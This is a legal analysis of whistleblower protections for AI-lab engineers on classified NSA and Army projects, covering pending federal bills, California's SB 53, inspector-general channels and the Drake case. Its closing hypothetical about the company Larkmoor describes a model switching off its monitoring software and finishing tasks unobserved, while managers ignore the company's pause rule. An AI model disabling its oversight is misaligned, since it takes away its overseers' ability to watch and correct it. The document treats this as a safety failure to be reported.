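Congress has been explicit when it wanted to permit classified disclosures. Its law on UAP reports and its December 2024 change to the urgent-concern procedure both exempt certain reports from the secrecy laws and require employees to use approved channels. *Egan* also supports the lab's reading, because courts defer to the executive on access to secrets unless Congress "specifically" provides otherwise. The phrase "any lawful act" comes from older laws on corporate fraud, including Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses it to protect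 lawful reporting of fraud. The coverage of national security still has a purpose on the lab's reading, since it protects unclassified warnings as well as classified reports to people allowed to receive them.

However, "lawful" can't require the engineer to have kept every promise to the lab. The bill's sponsors complained that restrictive company agreements were discouraging reports to the government (Office of Sen. Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill would defeat its own purpose if breaking one of those agreements made a report unlawful.

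Breaches of government rules that are not crimes are harder to classify. For example, the engineer might call the right official on the wrong phone line. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. The whistleblower law for federal employees did not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and the Court held that this meant prohibited by statute, not by agency regulation. An engineer could use the case to argue for a narrow view of what is unlawful, but the Court was interpreting different wording and the information was not classified.

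The engineer also bears the risk of honest mistakes. The bill's reasonable-belief standard applies to whether there was a vulnerability or violation, but not to whether the disclosure was lawful. If the engineer sends a senator a memo they believe is unclassified, and an official later finds a classified detail in it, the lab could argue that the bill never protected the disclosure.

On the lab's reading, the bill would still protect an unclassified warning to any member of Congress and a classified report to a supervisor cleared for the program. It would also protect a classified complaint to an intelligence committee if the engineer had followed the urgent-concern procedure.

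### Could the government count as an employer?

Engineers on classified projects have as much to fear from the agency as from the lab, because the agency can take away their clearance. The bill almost certainly doesn't apply to the agency. It defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce, and courts normally assume that Congress does not mean the federal government when it uses that word. The general definition in 1 U.S.C. 1 lists individuals and private organizations but no government bodies. Congress must also state unmistakably that it is allowing damages claims against the federal government before anyone can collect them.

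The engineer's best reply is that the bill's list of employers ends with any "other individual or entity", and an agency is an entity. But to count as the employer, the agency would also have to pay the person who does the work, and the NSA pays the lab, which pays the engineer. A dispute over a clearance would therefore stay under section 3341(j), which doesn't let the engineer sue.

### How the bill would fit with section 3234

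S. 1792 has no exception for intelligence work and doesn't mention section 3234. The better reading is that the bill would add a right to sue to the protection that section 3234 already gives. A lab might argue that only section 3234 should govern intelligence contractors, because it is older and more specific and Congress chose to leave its enforcement to the president. But courts usually apply overlapping statutes together unless they conflict, and a lab can obey both of these by not retaliating.

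Section 3234 and S. 1792 protect reports to lists of recipients that only partly overlap. Suppose the engineer gives classified logs to a cleared investigator in the office of the NSA's inspector general, and the lab fires them for it. Section 3234 plainly protects the report but doesn't let the engineer sue. S. 1792 would allow lawsuits, but it may not protect this report because its list omits inspectors general. The engineer could therefore have the weakest claim under the new law after choosing the most careful way to report.

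Engineers could reduce this risk by also reporting to a supervisor who is cleared for the program, because both laws protect reports to supervisors. If the lab then fired them, they could base their lawsuit on the report to the supervisor. They would need evidence that this report contributed to the firing, and the lab might dispute that it did if it acted only after hearing from the inspector general.

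The bill does not address the state secrets privilege, which could still end such a lawsuit, or *Egan*, which could block it if the engineer had lost their clearance.

### The defense-bill amendment

S. 1792 went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee the day it was introduced. *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, described it and its House companion, H.R. 3460, as still pending. Neither had become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends in early January, and a bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then has to be reintroduced.

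In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing an amendment to the Senate's annual defense policy bill, listed as number 6115 in the Congressional Record (2026) for June 24. Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment's protections as "nearly identical" to those of S. 1792 and thought it had the best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress passes a defense bill every year. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, though S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

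The Record shows that the senators submitted the amendment and that it was to "lie on the table", which means it was available for later consideration. Hundreds of amendments reach this stage each year, and this one appears not to have received a vote. Negotiators could still add the language to the final defense bill. The committees that write that bill also oversee military secrets, so they would be well placed to add a rule on classified reports.

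### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House version of S. 1792. His office's discussion draft of a broader AI law, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), has a narrower whistleblower section. That section copies the recipients, the Labor Department procedure, the remedies and the words "lawful act" from S. 1792, but it limits an AI violation to a breach of federal law and drops the separate category of security vulnerabilities. The draft was still circulating in August, and Congress has not enacted it.

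The draft partly makes up for this by creating new federal duties whose violation employees could report. For example, developers of the most advanced models would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and could not knowingly make inaccurate statements about catastrophic risk in their published reports. These duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The whistleblower section has no expiry date, but employees would have fewer violations to report once the duties expired.

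The draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of 5 U.S.C. 2302(b), the main whistleblower law for federal employees. Paragraph (8) covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so the reference could protect much of what the narrower definition excludes. A lab would argue that a private engineer's report can never fall "under" a law for federal employees. The engineer could answer that this reading would make the reference nearly useless, because the draft is mainly about private workers.

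If the engineer is right, the draft would address secrets more directly than S. 1792 does. Paragraph (8) generally doesn't protect disclosures of information that an executive order requires to be kept secret, except in reports to an inspector general or the Special Counsel. It also protects some classified reports to Congress if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and the report reveals no intelligence sources or methods. That rule might protect an engineer on an Army project but wouldn't protect one on an NSA project.

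The draft would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Section 1102.5 should remain enforceable because it covers every industry. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is less certain to, though an engineer could argue that it regulates how companies treat their employees, not how they develop models. Many of the safety duties in the rest of SB 53 would probably be unenforceable.

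### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Members of Congress have proposed three larger measures to regulate advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reported that none had become law and that SAFE AI was still a discussion draft, so any whistleblower terms could change. According to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried in August to get a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language prompted by the Hugging Face incident.

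According to Transformer, each proposal would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The regulator would be an obvious "appropriate regulatory official" under S. 1792, a term that now has no obvious meaning. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where engineers could speak to them directly. But the regulator could receive information about a classified program only if it had staff with security clearances and the agency that controlled the information gave them access.

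### What supporters want, and who objects

The Office of Sen. Grassley announced that consumer, labor and anti-fraud groups had endorsed S. 1792. Many supporters would like a stronger bill. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin writes that the bill should also protect employees who report that a company has broken its own safety rules. She notes that it offers no financial rewards like those securities regulators pay to informants.

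Gitau and colleagues propose the longest list of changes. They would protect employees who report violations of state AI laws or refuse unlawful orders. Courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise. Companies would face fines of up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation. The proposals would also include equity in back pay and bar employers from using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports. Some of the proposals would do little for engineers on classified projects. Protection for workers on visas, for instance, would rarely matter to cleared staff, nearly all of whom are US citizens.

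They also want to protect employees who go public after other channels have failed, or when a danger is serious and imminent, but not if the disclosure involves classified information. That limit is sensible, but it leaves open how an employee should report a classified danger to the officials listed in the bill.

In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold found no substantial industry pushback against the bill. They thought its demands on companies were light because it requires them only to refrain from retaliating. They took seriously the business concern that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees give valuable secrets to competitors. In their view, the bill guards against this by protecting only reports made to government officials or people inside the company. The business groups that called "substantial danger" too subjective in California could make the same complaint about the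 federal bill.

Security officials do not appear to have objected publicly to the proposed law, though they would have reason to. Its list of recipients, like the one in section 4701, could mislead an employee into taking a classified file to the wrong office.

### What a clause on classified reports would need

Congress could reduce that risk by copying section 4712's rule on classified information into the bill. This would warn employees but give them no new way to report. A more useful clause would:

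- name the relevant inspectors general as recipients, and limit classified reports to them, the congressional committees that oversee the program, and supervisors cleared for it
- establish that these recipients have a need to know, and that a report to them by approved means does not violate sections 793 and 798, the classification rules or any secrecy agreement
- require the inspector general to arrange a secure channel within a fixed time, such as seven days
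- preserve job protection for an employee who reasonably but wrongly believed that the information was unclassified or that the recipient could have it
- make clear that the right to sue adds to section 3234

The executive branch would probably object, as it did in 1998, to any rule that lets whistleblowers give Congress classified information without an agency's approval. Congress could avoid most of that dispute by leaving the urgent-concern procedure unchanged and authorizing direct classified reports only to inspectors general, who work inside the executive branch.

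The clause would also need to let employees prove in court that they made a protected report without revealing its contents. A cleared inspector general could certify to the Labor Department or a judge that the employee had reported a matter covered by the law, on a given date and by approved means. The employee would then have to prove only that the lab knew about the report and that it contributed to the firing, mostly with ordinary emails and personnel records. The lab would still need a fair chance to defend itself, so if its real reason for the firing was classified, the judge might have to rely on an unclassified summary or dismiss the case.

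## How the official channels have worked in practice

How inspectors general have handled past complaints is the best available guide to how they would handle one about a dangerous model. The best-known case involves Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official. Auditors confirmed serious problems with a program he had criticized, and prosecutors later charged him under the Espionage Act.

### Thomas Drake and Trailblazer

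In the early 2000s the NSA needed a new system to sort the digital communications it collected. Some of its staff had built a prototype called ThinThread, but Michael Hayden, the agency's director, chose a multibillion-dollar program called Trailblazer. According to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017), Hayden rejected ThinThread because intelligence lawyers feared it would not work on a global scale and would collect too much data about Americans.

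Supporters of ThinThread complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in 2002. The complainants included William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, who were among the people behind the prototype, and Diane Roark, a Republican staffer on the House intelligence committee. The Intercept counts Drake as a fifth. Eddington, who discussed the complaint with ThinThread's developers while advising a member of Congress, names only the other four.

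Drake's part in the audit that followed is better documented. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation*, he helped the auditors from January 2003 to December 2004 and visited their temporary office at NSA headquarters about a dozen times. He gave them emails and test reports on both systems, and pointed out what he considered gross waste and breaches of financial recordkeeping rules. The auditors said he helped them obtain information that the program's staff had not readily provided.

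The inspector general issued the audit report on December 15, 2004. According to a passage that emptywheel (2011) reproduced from a court filing, the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available to analysts, which supported the central complaint about Trailblazer. The NSA disputed the findings, according to Drake's comments in The Washington Times (2011). The public could not judge the findings until 2011, when POGO obtained a redacted copy of the report.

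Meanwhile, Drake had been talking to a reporter. The Baltimore Sun published a series of articles about the NSA in 2006, and the agency's security staff came to suspect that he was a source. The FBI searched his home on November 28, 2007. In a voluntary interview, he admitted giving the reporter unclassified information, including some marked for official use only, and acknowledged that he might have passed on classified information too. The NSA suspended his access to classified information and put him on paid leave. In April 2008 it told him it was revoking his clearance and proposed to fire him. He resigned two days later.

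In 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten felony counts. The Espionage Act charges were for keeping national defense information without authorization, not for giving it to the reporter. POGO's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste* notes that most of those charges concerned documents related to his help to the auditors. In 2011 the Justice Department dropped all ten felony counts, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer.

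### What Drake's case shows about the official channel

Drake's contact with the reporter was not protected, but the inspector general later found that his help with the audit was a protected disclosure. It is less clear whether the law protected his handling of the documents that led to the Espionage Act charges, because an employee may lawfully show a document to an auditor and still commit a crime by keeping a copy at home. Prosecutors never proved that Drake had committed that crime. Still, a lab engineer is safer leaving the evidence on the approved system and asking the investigator to preserve it.

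People who distrust the official channels often cite Drake's prosecution. The charges came more than five years after the audit and followed an investigation into leaks to the press, so his case doesn't show that the government prosecuted him for going to an inspector general. POGO reported a belief that the prosecution grew out of the search for the people who had told The New York Times about warrantless wiretapping. But cooperating with the auditors did not protect him from that search. The FBI also searched the homes of the four other complainants in 2007. Prosecutors never charged them, but Eddington wrote that the complaint "altered their lives forever".

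Drake's representatives filed a complaint in December 2010 alleging that the NSA had retaliated against him, but the inspector general would not investigate while the criminal case was pending. The inspector general opened a narrow investigation in March 2012 and found no reprisal. The officials who suspended Drake's access, put him on leave and moved to fire him testified that they had not known about his help with the audit. Drake believed the NSA knew, because he had visited the auditors openly and used his badge to enter their office.

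That finding covered only events in 2007 and 2008. Drake also alleged that the NSA had gradually reduced his duties in 2004 and 2005, during and just after the audit. The inspector general judged it impractical to investigate events that old, so the investigation left out the period when reprisal for the audit was most likely.

An engineer today would have some protections that Drake lacked, because the NSA took these actions before PPD-19 and the statutory bans on reprisal in intelligence work existed. But Drake was a government employee, and a lab engineer would also have to worry about reprisal by a private employer.

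### Counting reprisal claims

No published statistic covers reprisal claims across all the intelligence agencies. A 2019 law requires the agencies' inspectors general to notify the Office of the Intelligence Community Inspector General of relevant whistleblower complaints. That office reported in 2026 that only a few of the agencies' offices take part and that staff combine their reports by hand. It asked for money or explicit authority to build an automated system.

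The same office started an inspection of alleged reprisals against whistleblowers, but its new leadership halted it in 2017. Seenthis' *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*, a repost of a news article, describes a nearly complete draft that covered 190 alleged reprisals in six agencies, including the CIA and the NSA. The agencies had ruled for the whistleblower in one case, after 742 days. Other cases had been open for longer, and one complainant had been waiting since 2010. Some of the 190 cases were still open, so the success rate among decided cases was somewhat higher than one in 190.

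The Intelligence Community Inspector General closed six reprisal investigations between October 2025 and March 2026, partly upholding one complaint and rejecting five. That is too few cases to reliably estimate how often complaints succeed. The complainant in the partly upheld case worked for ODNI and alleged that it had failed to pay for some work and had twice denied a promotion. The inspector general referred the case to ODNI's chief operating officer with one recommendation.

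In one of the rejected claims, a contractor's employee alleged that two ODNI employees had cut off access to computer systems and recommended that the main contractor end the complainant's contract. An agency that wanted to remove a critic could do the same to a lab engineer. The published summary gives no reasons for rejecting the claim, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was weak or the investigators missed something.

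The cases also appear to involve long delays. Four of the six case numbers begin with "23", and if that is the year the office opened them, those complainants waited at least 21 months. External review is slow too. In those six months, the office closed three requests for review, received five new ones and was still evaluating 28. At that pace, it would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even with no new requests. In February 2026, the office moved the program to its lawyers, partly to speed up decisions.

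The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has better data on delay. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) covered all complaints, not only those about reprisal, at six intelligence inspectors general in fiscal 2017 and 2018. The six offices received 5,794 complaints and opened 960 investigations, about one for every six complaints. By August 2019 they had closed 873 investigations, which took an average of 113 to 410 days, depending on the office. The 87 still open had lasted 589 days on average.

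GAO also found that three of the six offices did not consistently document that they had notified people who alleged reprisal. Complainants need those notices to know their rights and follow their cases. The offices accepted all 23 of GAO's recommendations, but progress was uneven. By late 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's inspector general had set time limits for reprisal investigations, but the intelligence community's inspector general had not finished revising its investigations manual, partly because of staff shortages.

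The Pentagon's inspector general handles complaints from ordinary defense contractors. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2017) found that the office missed its deadlines in more than 83% of the civilian and contractor reprisal investigations it closed in fiscal 2013 through 2015. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019) found that about 85% of the office's reprisal and senior-misconduct investigations ran late in fiscal 2018. Engineers on Army contracts can eventually sue rather than keep waiting, an option that engineers on NSA contracts don't have.

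### Why so few claims succeed

A low success rate could mean that the protection is weak, that most claims are weak, or both. An employee who expects to lose a job over poor work has a reason to present an earlier complaint as whistleblowing, and filing a claim is easy. If managers mostly obey the ban on reprisal, most of the remaining claims should fail, so a low rate could even be a sign that the law is working.

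It could equally mean that investigators miss real reprisals. Those who conduct the first review work inside the accused agency. The manager usually controls the records and can offer an ordinary reason for the decision, and the employee must show that the manager knew about the report. People with strong cases may also accept a quiet settlement or leave for another job, so the cases that reach a ruling are not a random sample of reprisals.

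Even so, weak claims alone are unlikely to explain the figures in the halted inspection. Even if nine in ten claims were baseless, accurate investigators would eventually uphold about 19 of 190. Outsiders could test this better by reopening a random sample of rejected claims and counting how many they would decide differently. GAO's 2020 review examined timing, training and procedures, not whether inspectors general had decided cases correctly.

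### The firing of inspectors general

An inspector general also has to be able to criticize an administration without fear of dismissal. In 2020, President Trump fired Michael Atkinson, who had handled the Ukraine complaint. On January 24, 2025, he fired 17 more inspectors general. *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, an Associated Press story reprinted by AM 920 The Answer, reports that the firings covered all but two of the cabinet agencies' inspectors general. Each of the 17 received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities".

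Eight of them sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department. His former office investigates reprisals against defense contractors' employees and takes urgent-concern complaints from NSA contractors. None of the eight was an intelligence agency's own inspector general when the president fired them. They argued that the president had to give Congress 30 days' notice and a specific reason for each removal, and had given neither.

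The administration argued that the law did not require the president to delay the removals for 30 days after notifying Congress, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*. America First Legal, a conservative legal group that supported the administration, made a broader constitutional argument in a brief for Eric Soskin, a former transportation inspector general. It argued that presidents may normally remove the officials they appoint at will, and that reinstating the eight would make executive officials less accountable. On this view, voters can hold a president responsible for the government only if the president controls the people who run it. But an inspector general's job includes reporting misconduct that the president's own appointees would prefer to hide.

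Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the president had broken the law, writing, "That much is obvious" (Spector, Reuters). But she refused to reinstate the eight. She reasoned that the president could give the required notice and remove them again, and that losing 30 days in office was not an irreparable injury.

Reyes put the remaining claims, which include back pay, on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In that 2026 case, about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Court held that the president must be able to remove subordinates. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) explains that the ruling left doubt about whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under another official's supervision, from removal. A district judge has since held that Congress can still protect some of them, relying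 on an 1886 precedent about officers whom department heads appoint. That precedent may not help the Pentagon's inspector general, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent.

The fired inspectors general can argue that their case is different, because the law lets a president fire them for almost any reason and requires only notice and an explanation. A court could uphold that requirement without limiting whom the president may remove. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth*, the judge told both sides in July 2026 to prepare requests for a final ruling without a trial. The judge does not appear to have issued one by early December.

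*Slaughter* also affects the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears reprisal claims from ordinary federal employees. After the decision, the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that lets the president remove the board's members at will. Baker and colleagues argue that employees no longer get an impartial hearing from the board. The board hears claims from some of the government employees who could confirm a lab engineer's account, though not from lab engineers themselves.

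The firings could discourage employees from reporting, but the public figures don't show a drop. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's hotline received 169 complaints from October 2024 to March 2025, 247 in the next six months and 318 in the six months after that. Of those 318, 111 came from ODNI, which was reorganizing, and 101 from members of the public. Only 17 came from the NSA and 14 from the CIA, but both agencies also have their own inspectors general. The increase could reflect more problems, more trust or better publicity. It is also weak evidence about reporting to the Pentagon inspector general's office, whose head the president fired.

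In June 2026 two Republicans, Representative Rick Crawford and Senator Chuck Grassley, introduced a bill that would give the intelligence community's inspector general's office law enforcement authority, according to Legis1. The inspector general had asked for investigators who could execute warrants and make arrests, arguing that they would also strengthen whistleblower protection. Those powers could help the office obtain hidden evidence, but they would not protect the inspector general from being fired.

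### Reprisal claims at AI companies

There is almost no evidence yet that staff at AI companies use the new protections. The nearest public example is a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed in a California court in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected his attempts to add safety measures to the company's Grok chatbot. Kim says Ba fired him just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. xAI and its parent, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

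Kim lost his job in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so his suit can't show how well that law protects employees. He is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. In his complaint, Kim says he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. If he relies on section 1102.5, that wording connects his safety concerns to lawbreaking, as the section requires. xAI could answer that he predicted violations but did not report one. No outcome appears to be public.

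A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to establish why a company fired someone. Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in January 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with any issues she had raised. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone and that the company fired her after a leave of absence.

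The order of events is consistent with either account. A company that wanted to remove a critic might use a colleague's accusation to do it, but the accusation could still be true. Both accounts could also be true, if the discrimination complaint was sincere and her opposition made managers readier to act on it. The press accounts don't establish when the accusation arrived, who decided to fire her, or how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct, all of which an investigator would need to know.

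Beiermeister might not have a whistleblower claim even if her opposition contributed to her dismissal. Objecting to sexual content is very different from the warnings about catastrophic risk that SB 53 protects. Section 1102.5 would protect her only if she had reported something she reasonably believed was illegal, such as a breach of child-protection rules. If she could show that, and that the report probably contributed to her dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI.

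An engineer on a classified project would have more trouble proving reprisal. The manager's emails about the dismissal might discuss the project and be stored on a classified network that the engineer can no longer access. Colleagues who saw what happened might be unable to describe it to the engineer's lawyer without revealing classified information.

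## One lab, six disclosures: what may be said, and to whom

Larkmoor is a hypothetical San Francisco company that sells a commercial model to the public and supplies adapted versions to the NSA and an Army logistics command. Both government contracts are ordinary procurement contracts and are publicly known, but the work under them is classified. Larkmoor's revenue and training runs are big enough to make it a large frontier developer under SB 53.

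Each agency tested the model on its own classified network. In both trials the model switched off the software Larkmoor used to monitor it, then finished its task unobserved. In the safety framework published on its website, Larkmoor promises to suspend any deployment in which a model disables its monitoring, pending an internal review. Managers on both projects restarted the monitor and carried on. The trial results are classified.

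Breaking that promise is illegal under SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can sue for. Larkmoor's employees can therefore report a broken promise as a violation of law, which is usually easier to defend than a prediction of disaster.

Larkmoor could argue that its promises about government deployments were never legally part of its SB 53 framework, because these frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, which excludes lawful federal activity. It could also argue that pausing would have strictly conflicted with its federal contracts, which would then override SB 53. Neither argument looks strong. The risk came from Larkmoor's own product escaping its own monitor, and a contract that doesn't mention pauses probably doesn't forbid them. Even if a court sided with the company, employees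 who had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a violation would keep their protection.

### Telling the NSA's inspector general

The engineer on the NSA project asks the agency's inspector general for a meeting with an investigator who has the right access, and describes the trial at that meeting. This disclosure is lawful, and section 3234 forbids Larkmoor from punishing the engineer for it. "Mismanagement" is the easiest category to use, because managers ignored the company's own safety rule.

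Section 3234, as published on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, also rules out several excuses a manager might give. A report is still protected if the engineer made it aloud, while off duty, or long after the trial. It is also protected if the engineer first told a supervisor who had helped decide to carry on. Colleagues who later answer the inspector general's questions are protected too, provided they don't unlawfully reveal classified information.

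The remedy is much weaker than the protection, since nobody in the federal process can order Larkmoor to reinstate the engineer. The engineer should therefore tell the investigator that the company has broken its framework, and not only that the model misbehaved. A report of lawbreaking to a government agency can also fall under section 1102.5, which does allow a lawsuit. If the engineer's job includes managing this kind of risk, the engineer may also be able to get a quick court order under SB 53. The order wouldn't stop Larkmoor from disciplining the engineer for unrelated conduct, so the company may look for other grounds for discipline.

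No court appears to have tested these state claims on NSA work. The state secrets privilege or the loss of the engineer's clearance could end such a claim. An engineer who also wants Congress to hear about the trial has to start the urgent-concern procedure, because a complaint to the inspector general doesn't start it automatically.

### Telling a member of Congress

The engineer on the Army project writes to their local representative, who sits on the Agriculture Committee.

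The letter is almost certainly unlawful if it describes the trial. Members of Congress don't go through the clearance process, but the executive branch still expects them to have a need to know, and the Agriculture Committee doesn't oversee military AI. *FAQ for Whistleblowers*, an archived guidance page, explains that only people with courier credentials may carry classified material to Congress, and that an approved House or Senate office must receive it.

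In 1995 Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, told Representative Robert Torricelli that a Guatemalan colonel who had been on the CIA's payroll was linked to two deaths. Nuccio lost his access to compartmented intelligence even though Torricelli sat on the House intelligence committee. The Justice Department advised the panel reviewing his case on the law, but gave no opinion on whether he should keep that access. It advised that Congress could not constitutionally give employees a right to pass secrets to its members without official authorization, a position Congress has never accepted.

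Section 4701 lists any member of Congress as a recipient, so the engineer could argue that Larkmoor still can't fire them. But under guidance from the Justice Department's inspector general, a disclosure containing classified information is protected only if the person followed the rules for handling and sending it. The guidance doesn't bind a court, though a court would probably agree with it.

The engineer could instead write an unclassified letter saying that Larkmoor is breaking its published framework on Army work, that managers know, and that cleared staff on the committee overseeing the program could ask for details. That letter is lawful if it reveals nothing classified, and section 4701 probably protects it. The section covers a violation of "law, rule, or regulation" related to a Pentagon contract and doesn't limit this to federal law, so a breach of SB 53 could count. Larkmoor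 might argue that a state safety law is unrelated to its Army contract. To answer that, the engineer can also describe a specific danger to public safety, if that is possible without using the trial results.

This disclosure has the best remedy of the six because section 4701 can lead to a binding order or a jury trial. The inspector general who investigates the reprisal may not reveal information about the engineer without consent unless the law or the investigation requires it. But the company can show the jury any finding the inspector general makes against the engineer, so the first complaint is worth preparing as carefully as a lawsuit.

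The engineer should leave out anything they have heard about the NSA trial. They probably weren't entitled to know about it, and mentioning an intelligence activity could trigger the exclusion in section 4701 and take away their right to sue. If Larkmoor's Army deal were an "other transaction" agreement, the engineer might not have a right to sue at all.

### Using the company's anonymous channel

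Suppose a cleared engineer on either project decides to keep the matter inside Larkmoor and describes the trial in the anonymous reporting system that SB 53 requires. The company's safety lead, who has no clearance, then reads the report.

The engineer has made an unauthorized disclosure of classified information, possibly a crime, by using a system the law required the company to build. Telling the safety lead in person would also have been an unauthorized disclosure, even if the safety lead is the right person to fix the problem. An engineer who realizes the mistake should tell the company's security officer at once, without repeating the details, because the longer the message stays on an ordinary server, the more people may see it.

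The engineer could instead write that a named provision of the framework required a pause on one of the company's deployments and that no pause took place. The safety lead can then ask a cleared manager whether anyone did the review, or ask the government to clear a reviewer for the project. Section 1102.5, SB 53 and either section 3234 (for NSA work) or section 4701 (for Army work) might protect this message, depending on the engineer's job and the recipient's duties.

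Anonymity makes reprisal harder to prove under all of these laws, because an accused manager can say that nobody knew who wrote the message. The engineer should keep a copy of the unclassified message and of the monthly updates the company must send in reply. If a manager seems to have guessed who wrote the message, a note of what the manager said and when may be the only evidence of that.

Larkmoor could prevent most of these accidents with little effort. Section 1107.1, as reproduced on FindLaw, requires the company to tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. The law doesn't require the notice to warn that the channel is unsuitable for secrets, but the company is free to add that warning and the name of a cleared person to contact.

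### Telling California's attorney general

A Larkmoor employee tells the state attorney general that the company is not following its framework. The employee leaves out the trials, the networks and the model's behavior.

If the report really contains nothing classified, federal secrecy law does not prohibit it. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who makes it and allows them to sue for damages and reinstatement. A covered employee can also use SB 53.

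The hard part is writing a report that contains nothing classified. "Our model switched off its monitor while working for a government customer" paraphrases a classified result, even though it names neither the project nor the customer. The safest approach is to build the report entirely from unclassified material. If a manager sent an ordinary company email saying that the business couldn't pause for framework reviews, the employee can report the email. If the company's unclassified review log has no entry for the past six months, that is evidence too. The employee can then cite the provision of the framework that seems to require a review.

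An employee whose only knowledge comes from the classified trial is in a harder position. Even saying that something required a pause might reveal a classified fact to a reader who knows that Larkmoor has only two government customers. The contract's classification guidance may settle whether that statement is classified. If it doesn't, the employee has to ask an authorized official before sending anything. The employee could instead complain to an inspector general, and wouldn't have to separate classified from unclassified information.

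An employee's short report can still be useful because the attorney general can pass it to the federal government, where a cleared investigator could look into what the employee left out. Larkmoor may redact national security information from its published framework, but it must keep the full version for five years. The employee can point out that the full version exists without quoting the redacted part.

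### Red-teamers and former employees

Larkmoor hires an independent red-teamer, a specialist who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to test the commercial model. The red-teamer, who has no clearance, finds that the commercial model can also switch off its monitor. The finding is unclassified because it comes from the company's tests of its own product.

Secrecy law doesn't bar the red-teamer from reporting the finding to the state. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, with the date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. This finding might not qualify, because the law excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, and switching off a monitor isn't necessarily deceptive. But the office may still review the report.

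The red-teamer's protection is weak because SB 53 covers only employees. If Larkmoor ends the contract, their best argument may be that they were really an employee. California treats workers as employees unless the company can show, among other things, that it doesn't control how they work and that the work is outside its usual business. A safety tester who worked at Larkmoor's offices under its managers might count as an employee, and could then rely on section 1102.5 if they had reported a violation of law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act may also protect them from a trade secrets claim, though it doesn't require Larkmoor to hire them again. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover them directly.

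A red-teamer who works for a testing firm may have better protection than one who works alone, because section 4701 protects the firm's employees if the firm is a subcontractor on the Army project. Someone who works alone would have to argue that they are an "employee" of their own one-person business. The Senate's contractor bill would remove the need for that argument.

An engineer who left Larkmoor after the NSA trial is still bound by their secrecy agreement and isn't allowed to keep any documents, but they can describe what they remember to a cleared investigator and use the urgent-concern procedure. Larkmoor can no longer fire them, but it can give them a bad reference, withhold equity or sue. Section 3234 offers little protection against any of these, because it deals with actions such as demotion and dismissal.

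Exit agreements matter more for such a person. An engineer who signed one while employed has a good argument that its silencing term was illegal from the start, because SB 53 bans contracts that silence covered employees. The argument is weaker if Larkmoor offered the agreement only after the engineer had left, because the engineer was no longer an employee when they signed it.

### Talking to a journalist

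If a Larkmoor employee describes the classified trial to a journalist, the disclosure is a crime and no whistleblower law protects it, even if the employee went to the inspector general first and heard nothing for a year. Confirming details the journalist already has is also a disclosure.

An employee who tells the journalist only that Larkmoor isn't following its published framework probably breaks no secrecy law if they draw only on unclassified material. Someone who has signed the compartmented-intelligence agreement may need the government's approval before giving a journalist anything in writing about related work. The company's confidentiality agreement probably forbids the conversation. None of the laws in the earlier examples lists the press as a recipient, so Larkmoor can usually fire the employee for talking to the journalist.

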